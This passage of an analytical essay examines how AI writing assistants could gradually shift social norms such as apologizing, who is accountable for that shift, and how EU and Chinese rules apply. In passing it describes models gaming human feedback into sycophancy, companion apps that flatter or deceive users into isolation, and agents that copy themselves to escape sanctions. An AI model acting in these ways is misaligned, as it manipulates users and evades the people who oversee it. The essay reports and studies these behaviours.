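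Many people might accept an assistant that says a joke about a tremor could hurt someone. But the same ability could let a government make every assistant reprimand impolite speech. Leibo and colleagues call this "relatively dystopian" for liberal democracies, though they think some other societies would mind it less. They find Sunstein's defense of deliberate norm change coherent but can't dismiss their intuitions about government overreach. They suggest looking for ways to make such tinkering harder. A company could do much the same by setting a default, without any law.

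They also suggest that developers could disclose the norms they build into their assistants, which would answer part of the complaint about consent. But a widely read disclosure, like the newspaper in the imagined town, would let people know what everyone else is hearing, and so might speed up the change in norms.

In the closest experiments, by Cheng and colleagues, people who read disapproving replies from an assistant were more willing to repair a quarrel than people who read endorsing ones. The experiments didn't measure whether participants accepted the assistant's right to disapprove, or whether the people around them changed their expectations.

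Gu and colleagues propose an assistant that is courteous without being servile or flattering. It would stay neutral when users give blunt orders, respond calmly but firmly to demeaning ones, and tell users when a request is uncivil. It would also make clear that it is a machine, especially when passing users on to a human. Gu and colleagues want to protect the way users treat other people, and don't claim that politeness toward a machine is valuable in itself.

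Deciding what counts as uncivil is difficult. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which posts by drag queens often received high toxicity scores because they contained insults that the community uses playfully. An assistant that made the same mistake would impose one group's manners on another.

Some of the features might also work against each other. An assistant that stands up for itself seems more like a person, so users may be more likely to carry habits they form with it, including good habits, over to people. Reminders that it is a machine should make any carryover less likely. Gu and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether their design would help or have unintended effects. They suggest comparing it with a highly deferential assistant and tracking how users of each treat other people.

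### Assistants that adapt

Tomašev and colleagues want to avoid assistants that hold people to their old values. They cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what a person cares about. An assistant that anchors her to her present values might keep her from having them. Their solution is to let the assistant's influence, α, fall whenever the user lags behind her surroundings:

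dα/dt = −ηα(V − E)² + r(α₀ − α).

V is again what she values, and E is what would suit her surroundings best. The first term reduces the assistant's influence, α, while V lags behind E, at a rate set by η. The second returns α to its normal level, α₀, at rate r. If the gap between V and E stays at d, α settles at rα₀/(r + ηd²). If α₀ is 0.8 and, for illustration, r is 0.1 and η is 1, a gap of 0.5 reduces α to 0.23.

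In a simulation of a sudden change in norms, this let the user adjust much faster than a constant influence of 0.8 did. But the assistant's picture of her stayed near her old values, so the assistant pulled her back toward them once she had adapted. This problem was smaller when the assistant also updated its picture faster during the change. The researchers warn that rapid updating could make a real system swing back and forth.

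The main difficulty is that an assistant would have to know E, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need a substitute for it. Suppose the substitute is the current behavior of the people around the user. If they start ridiculing the ill and the user still objects, her objection counts as a lag under the formula, and the assistant stops supporting her values until she accepts the ridicule.

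Tomašev and colleagues also call for assistants that can reason about values. They cite Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which contrasts predictable rules with judgment that can adapt to new situations. They expect an assistant with good judgment to cope better when norms change. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it, because their simulation includes no reasoning. An assistant that decides which changes deserve support would also no longer be just following norms.

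### Users who watch for drift

The last proposal leaves assistants as they are and trains the people who use them. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) use "drift" to mean a gradual, often unnoticed change in how a person thinks or acts after repeated contact with AI. They worry about drift that nobody notices or manages, but they don't consider drift harmful in itself, since people can also learn this way.

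They recommend simple routines for four moments. Before starting, a user decides whether she wants a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. If an answer seems unusually smooth and leaves her very confident, she asks for the strongest counterargument. Over days or weeks, she watches for signs such as repeatedly asking the same question, and pauses or looks for alternatives when she notices them. Before acting, she checks with an independent source, and for an important decision she also waits. She could also instruct the assistant to play devil's advocate, so she doesn't have to remember to ask.

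Lopez-Lopez and colleagues leave testing these routines to future research. The failed warnings in the autocomplete experiments are a reason for caution, but a practiced routine might still work because, unlike a general warning, it gives a person something to do.

The routines are less suited to detecting a change in a norm. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues note that one person's drift can lower the standards of a whole family, including members who don't use AI. If a user checks her view of apologies with her sister, her sister's view may have changed too. Several of the routines also apply mainly to decisions with real consequences. But whether people keep apologizing depends largely on short, everyday messages, which few users would think important enough to check.

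## Who is accountable for norm drift

No design can rule out norm drift, and people who regret a change will want to know who is accountable for it. They may be asking who caused it, who deserves blame, who legally owes compensation, or who has a duty to watch for such changes and correct them.

The same person is often the answer to several of these questions. A driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist caused the injury, deserves blame and owes compensation. But the answers can differ. A man who sends his AI assistant's draft without adding an apology contributes slightly to the decline of apologies, though hardly anyone would blame him. A manufacturer that took care may still owe compensation for a defective kettle, and firefighters have a duty to put out fires they didn't start.

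### A country with three assistants

In a hypothetical country, three companies' assistants have equal shares of the market. Before the assistants became popular, people apologized after 80 percent of the quarrels for which they were partly to blame. Five years later, they apologize after 50 percent. Researchers who have solved the problem of attribution find that the rate would have fallen to 70 percent without the assistants, so the assistants account for 20 of the 30 percentage points.

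None of the companies wanted people to apologize less. The model developers paid raters to compare pairs of draft messages, and the raters tended to prefer short, confident drafts, which rarely contained an apology. So the models learned to leave apologies out. A messaging company built one of the models into its app and instructed it to keep drafts under 40 words. Most users sent the drafts it offered.

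Even when the total effect is known, it is hard to say how much of it each company caused. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands", because so many people contribute to a result that no one seems responsible for it. Suppose three companies' assistants each directly lower the rate of apologies by 4 points, for a total of 12. Once the direct effect is large enough, other people stop apologizing too, and the total fall reaches 20 points.

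| Direct effect needed before others follow | Fall with all three assistants | Fall with any two | Difference made by each assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 20 points | 20 points | None |
| 10 points | 20 points | 8 points | 12 points |

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If other people follow once the norm has fallen 7 points, none of the three companies is liable under this test, because any two assistants would have been enough to make others follow. If people follow only after a fall of 10 points, each company is the cause of 12 points under the same test, which adds up to 36 points when the total fall was 20. The companies behaved the same way in both cases, and none of them could have known which threshold applied.

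Courts have sometimes assigned liability without knowing which company caused a harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed liability for a drug to be divided among its makers by market share, because the plaintiff could not tell whose product her mother had taken. But that plaintiff had a diagnosed illness, and missing apologies harm each person only slightly, across a whole country.

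If people fail to apologize after 50 percent of quarrels, and would have failed to after 30 percent without AI assistants, then assistants account for 20 of every 50 missing apologies, or 40 percent. A civil court typically requires a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss. Without better evidence about their own quarrels, all claimants who never received an apology would therefore lose, even though assistants caused 40 percent of the missing apologies. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, would not help them much either, because courts don't normally treat a missing apology as a loss that calls for compensation.

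Blame usually requires that someone intended the harm or could have foreseen it. The developers intended to produce drafts that people liked. They might have noticed that apologies were disappearing from the drafts, but they would have found it much harder to foresee that people would stop expecting apologies from one another, especially if the norm held for years before it changed. That excuse weakens as researchers publish more about how defaults affect users.

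People would also disagree about how much harm was done. The fall in apologies is 30 points compared with the year before the assistants arrived, but 20 compared with the trend that would have continued without them. Someone who thinks people used to apologize far too readily may see no harm at all. Without an agreed baseline, the parties can't settle how much anyone should repair.

### Who knew, who could act and who gained

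Intention and proof of individual harm give little help in dividing responsibility here, but knowledge, control and benefit give more.

| Party | What it could know | What it could change | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How often each version of their model drafts an apology | The default for all users of their model | Popular drafts, and revenue |
| Companies that deploy the models | How customers use the drafts in their own product | Their own instructions to the model | A more convenient product |
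| Raters | The two drafts in front of them | One rating among many thousands | Wages |
| Users | Their own quarrels and messages | Their own messages | Time, and escape from an awkward task |
| Regulators | Whatever they measure or require companies to report | The rules for all three companies | Nothing directly |
| The assistants | The current conversation and any stored notes | Their output, as far as training allows | Nothing that anyone has identified |

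Developers are the most accountable by all three standards. They can count the apologies in a thousand test drafts before and after every update, which no one else can do as easily. But each developer controls only its own default, and one that restored apologies might lose users to the other two. That pressure makes a developer less blameworthy for failing to act alone, but it doesn't excuse withholding the test results.

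The model's developer may never have known about the messaging company's 40-word limit. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an AI agent may combine a base model from one company with further training from another and data from a third. It compares finding the responsible party to the credit assignment problem in machine learning, which is the problem of working out which parts of a system to adjust after an error. On this view, correction should go where it will improve the system. The 40-word limit is a good target because the messaging company could remove it in an afternoon. An individual rater is a poor target because, if she had favored longer drafts, the other raters would have outvoted her.

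Users are less accountable than the developers, even though they directly controlled whether they apologized. A user who deliberately used the assistant to avoid an apology he knew he owed is to blame for that, but most of the others made a small omission that would have been harmless if few people had made it. The regulators didn't cause the drift, so their responsibility is mainly to watch for it and repair it. They are the only party that can set rules for all three companies at once.

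### Iris Marion Young on shared responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young addressed responsibility for harms of this kind in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her central example is Sandy, a single mother who has to move because the owner of her building plans to redevelop it. Sandy can't find an affordable apartment within reach of her job, and she faces homelessness. The people she deals with treat her decently and break no law. Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice because it results from many people pursuing their own aims within accepted rules.

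Young argues that in such cases everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to work with others, mostly through politics, to change it. This responsibility concerns future action and doesn't imply guilt. She thinks looking for culprits is the wrong approach to these cases, but she still accepts blaming and suing people who have done an identifiable wrong.

People who share a responsibility can have unequal parts in it. Young lists four things that affect what a person should do: how much power she has over the process, how much she benefits from it, how much interest she has in changing it, and how well she can draw on a group that already acts together. In the country with three assistants, the developers have the most power and benefit greatly. People who are often wronged have an interest in reviving apologies. Employers' associations, unions and schools could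 act together more easily than scattered users. For instance, a firm's staff might agree not to let an assistant write to a colleague after a quarrel.

In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that a responsibility that never leads to blame lets people off too easily. If someone has a duty to help change a situation and has done nothing a year later, she has failed in that duty, and it seems odd not to blame her. The objection is especially serious for powerful companies. The three developers could agree that everyone shares responsibility for apologies, pay for posters reminding people to read their drafts, and leave the defaults unchanged.

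Young's emphasis on power partly answers this, since she would expect much more of the developers than of the people reading the posters. The objection still applies to a version of her view that excludes all blame for inaction, but one can accept the objection and keep most of her account. Suppose by the end of the second year, the assistants have reduced apologies by 8 points, and a published study links the fall to the missing apologies in drafts. The developers might not have been to blame for those 8 points, but if they then do nothing, they may share the blame for the remaining 12. A forward-looking duty makes later blame possible, provided someone has measured the change and told those who could stop it.

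### Could an assistant have obligations of its own?

The table lists the assistants as having little knowledge and no known benefit, but a society might still find it useful to hold them responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. A society could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or settling whether it is conscious.

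The paper uses maritime law as its model. A ship can do great damage while its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and have it sold to pay a claim. Similarly, a court might seize an AI agent's funds or revoke the registration it needs to operate. The paper also draws on Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund for a slave to trade with and be liable only up to its value. Developers or owners might have to give an agent similar capital, or insurance, to cover damage it causes.

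These proposals mainly concern agents whose owners nobody can find, such as one that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper assumes that the companies supplying the underlying models are already accountable for them. Everyone knows who owns the assistants in the case of the apologies, so there is little need for a substitute defendant.

A substitute could even make things worse. If the law capped liability at the value of an agent's fund, a developer could profit from a popular default for five years and lose only the fund. The paper also lists reform among the purposes of sanctions, meaning that a sanction gives an agent feedback it can learn from. But an assistant trained by its developer can't reform itself by paying a fine.

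The proposal's treatment of successors does suit norm drift. The paper warns that a sanctioned agent could escape its penalty by copying itself under a new name, and describes systems in which a bad reputation passes to an agent's successors. Drift may take longer than the life of any one model, so a developer could claim that the model responsible has already been retired. A duty to repair should therefore outlast the model. When the owner is known, the simplest way to ensure this is to place the duty on the company.

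### The European ban on manipulation

European law already places duties on companies. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

| Condition | The case of the apologies |
|---|---|
| A company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or uses one | Met |
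| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful |
| The technique materially distorts behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable for users who never noticed the omission |
| The resulting behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful for any one quarrel |

Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody meant the system to manipulate people, for example when a model learns manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. This could cover some sycophancy. But the guidelines exclude "merely incidental" manipulative behavior, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

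The most promising argument concerns subliminal techniques, which the guidelines describe as influencing people who are unaware of the influence or its effects, including effects on how they form values and opinions. Participants in the autocomplete experiments were mostly unaware of any influence. But the guidelines' examples include images that flash too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. By contrast, a user can see and reread a draft that lacks an apology.

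The article also covers harm to a group, so a lawyer might argue that millions of missing apologies add up to such harm. She would still have to identify a prohibited technique and a plausible causal link from it to the harm. Under the guidelines, authorities should read the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawful persuasion is also outside the ban.

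The ban would more likely apply to a companion app that invents insults and attributes them to a user's friends to keep him from reconciling with them, if he cut himself off and suffered serious harm. It is much less suited to slow change caused by ordinary, visible text.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, so enforcement doesn't depend on finding a victim. That would help in the case of the apologies. But *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding, and authorities have to assess each case individually. A year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of them.

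### Duties to look for systemic risks

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This is closer to a duty to watch for drift, because developers must look for possible harm before anyone proves it has occurred. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by foreseeable negative effects on, among other things, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Norm drift could fit that part of the definition. But the risk must also be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, and a developer could argue that the duty doesn't apply because a much weaker model can also write a message that leaves out an apology.

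The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can meet the duty. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the types they have to consider include risks to "societal well-being". A developer could list norm drift under that heading, but nothing in the four mandatory risks requires it to.

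If a developer did list norm drift as a risk, it could use surveys and community consultations, which the code mentions as ways to study a model's effects on people. After a model's release, signatories must gather information about its effects, and the code suggests supporting studies by outside researchers as one way to do this. Signatories must also set criteria for which risks are acceptable. These criteria usually refer to a model's capabilities, but for risks outside the mandatory four, the code allows other criteria where capabilities are unsuitable. A developer could decide, for example, to investigate if the norm of apology falls by 5 points in a year.

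A bigger weakness is that each developer assesses only the risks from its own model. In the version of the case where others follow at 7 points, each of the three could correctly report that withdrawing its assistant would change nothing. Under the code, signatories are supposed to consider information about similar models, which might reveal the shared default, but nobody has to assess the three assistants' combined effect.

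Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to reduce the risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. They initially make that judgment themselves. The Commission can already intervene under Article 93 of the Act, which allows it to request measures from developers, including a model's withdrawal, but it would first have to establish that a change in manners is a systemic risk.

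### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, deal more directly with relationships between people. The law firm Latham & Watkins discusses them in the context of the rapid growth of companion apps in China. City-Yuwa, another law firm, has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 bars providers from pandering to users to the point of inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of their service to replace social interaction, control users' minds or induce dependence.

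These articles could apply to an AI companion that tells a lonely user every evening that his friends owe him an apology, until he relies on the companion and stops seeing his friends. Nobody would have to show that the companion lied or used a hidden technique. The damage to his friendships would itself count as harm, but the provider would be in breach only if the flattery also made him dependent.

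The rules would probably not cover most of the drift in the imagined country. Article 2 limits them to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. It leaves out customer service, question answering and work assistants unless they involve such interaction. A man who asks an assistant for a 40-word message to a colleague isn't having an emotional interaction with it, but if he also confides in it every night, the rules might cover that use.

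It may also be unclear which company has to comply. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules define the regulated parties too loosely, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. In the example, the messaging company would presumably be a direct provider and the developer of its model an indirect one. Separate duties would help clarify which company must remove the 40-word limit and which must retrain the model.

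According to City-Yuwa's translation, providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers users' ages, usage time and complaints, and how the provider handles emergencies, among other things. No item concerns how users treat other people. Article 10 does require providers to monitor risks and correct systematic errors, but a default that users like may not look like an error.

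Where no other law sets a penalty, the fines are small: at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health was harmed. Authorities can also stop a service from taking new users or, in serious cases, order the provider to shut it down, which would be a greater threat to a large company than the fines.

### Measuring the norm and opening the records

The imagined country would not have learned from either legal system that its norm was changing. It would have needed to survey people's expectations and conduct before the assistants became popular, and to repeat the survey every year. The survey need not be large. If the true rate of apologies fell from 80 to 76 percent in a year, comparing random samples of about 1,700 people from each year would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent significance level.

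Choosing which norms to include is harder. Nobody can tell in advance whether apologies, promptness or the habit of asking before visiting will decline. A survey could cover a hundred norms, but by the same standard about five would seem to change each year by chance. Researchers would therefore have to treat a single fall as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of drift.

Companies would also have to publish their defaults and any changes to them. The behavior documents that some developers already publish wouldn't reveal that a model omits apologies, because nobody wrote that down as a rule. Under the European code, developers give the EU's AI Office the principles a model should follow and its system prompt, but those wouldn't reveal the omission either. Giving every new version the same thousand requests and publishing the results would provide a better record. If the share of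 drafts with an apology fell from 60 to 35 percent after an update, anyone could see the change, whether or not the developer intended it.

Testing an assistant's drafts doesn't show how people use them, so outside researchers would also need usage data. They might ask how many people requested help writing a message after a quarrel, and how many added or removed an apology before sending it. Developers could release these counts without releasing any messages, and could withhold counts based on only a few people.

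The European code partly provides this. It requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their models, forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally lets a developer delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the access covers only the models and their recorded reasoning, not usage data. In China, Article 16 of the rules bars companies from passing users' interaction data to third parties unless another law provides for it or the person entitled to the data explicitly agrees. This protects users well, but a research program might need an exception if the ban also covers counts drawn from the data.

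### A body that could order a reversal

If the records showed that a default was driving the decline, an official body could order the three companies to change it together. No company would then lose users to the others by acting first, a problem none of them can solve alone. The change would also be technically easy, judging by how quickly OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. But the order would restore only the default, and people who no longer expect apologies might go on without them. A reversal would therefore work best early, when there is the least evidence that the default is responsible.

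The strongest reason to reject such a body is that it would itself supervise norms. Its officials would have to decide which changes are damage and which are progress, and they couldn't settle that with a baseline survey. A survey in 1950 would have recorded widespread disapproval of unmarried couples who lived together. Officials who treated those norms as the standard could have ordered any medium to stop making people more tolerant.

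A government could also use this power for its own ends. The Chinese rules that restrict flattery also forbid content that goes against "socialist core values" and require training data to conform to those values. The same enforcement system therefore protects both friendships and official values. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of these rules with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the Chinese approach builds values into the design of AI, while the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users choose their relationships with it, and step in only for extreme dangers such as suicide.

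The American approach avoids an official view of good manners, but it would do nothing about apologies, because each user's choice is harmless on its own. If the matter were left to the companies, three firms would still control what most drafts contain, and people who disliked the result could not vote them out.

A narrower power might avoid the worst problems of both. The body could suspend a change to an assistant's default behavior if the company had not disclosed the change and good evidence showed that it was altering how people treat one another. The suspension would expire after a fixed period unless a legislature extended it, and companies could challenge it in court. The body could also require assistants to ask users whether they want to apologize, but could not order assistants to recommend apologizing. Even these powers would not be neutral, since a suspension favors the older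 default and a question about apologizing reminds people that they could apologize. But a suspension would at least give the public time to argue about the change before it became hard to undo.

The case for surveys, published defaults and access to data is much stronger, because these measures don't require anyone to decide which norms are good. They would also help the body's opponents, who could use the same records to show that a norm had changed for other reasons or that most people preferred the new one.
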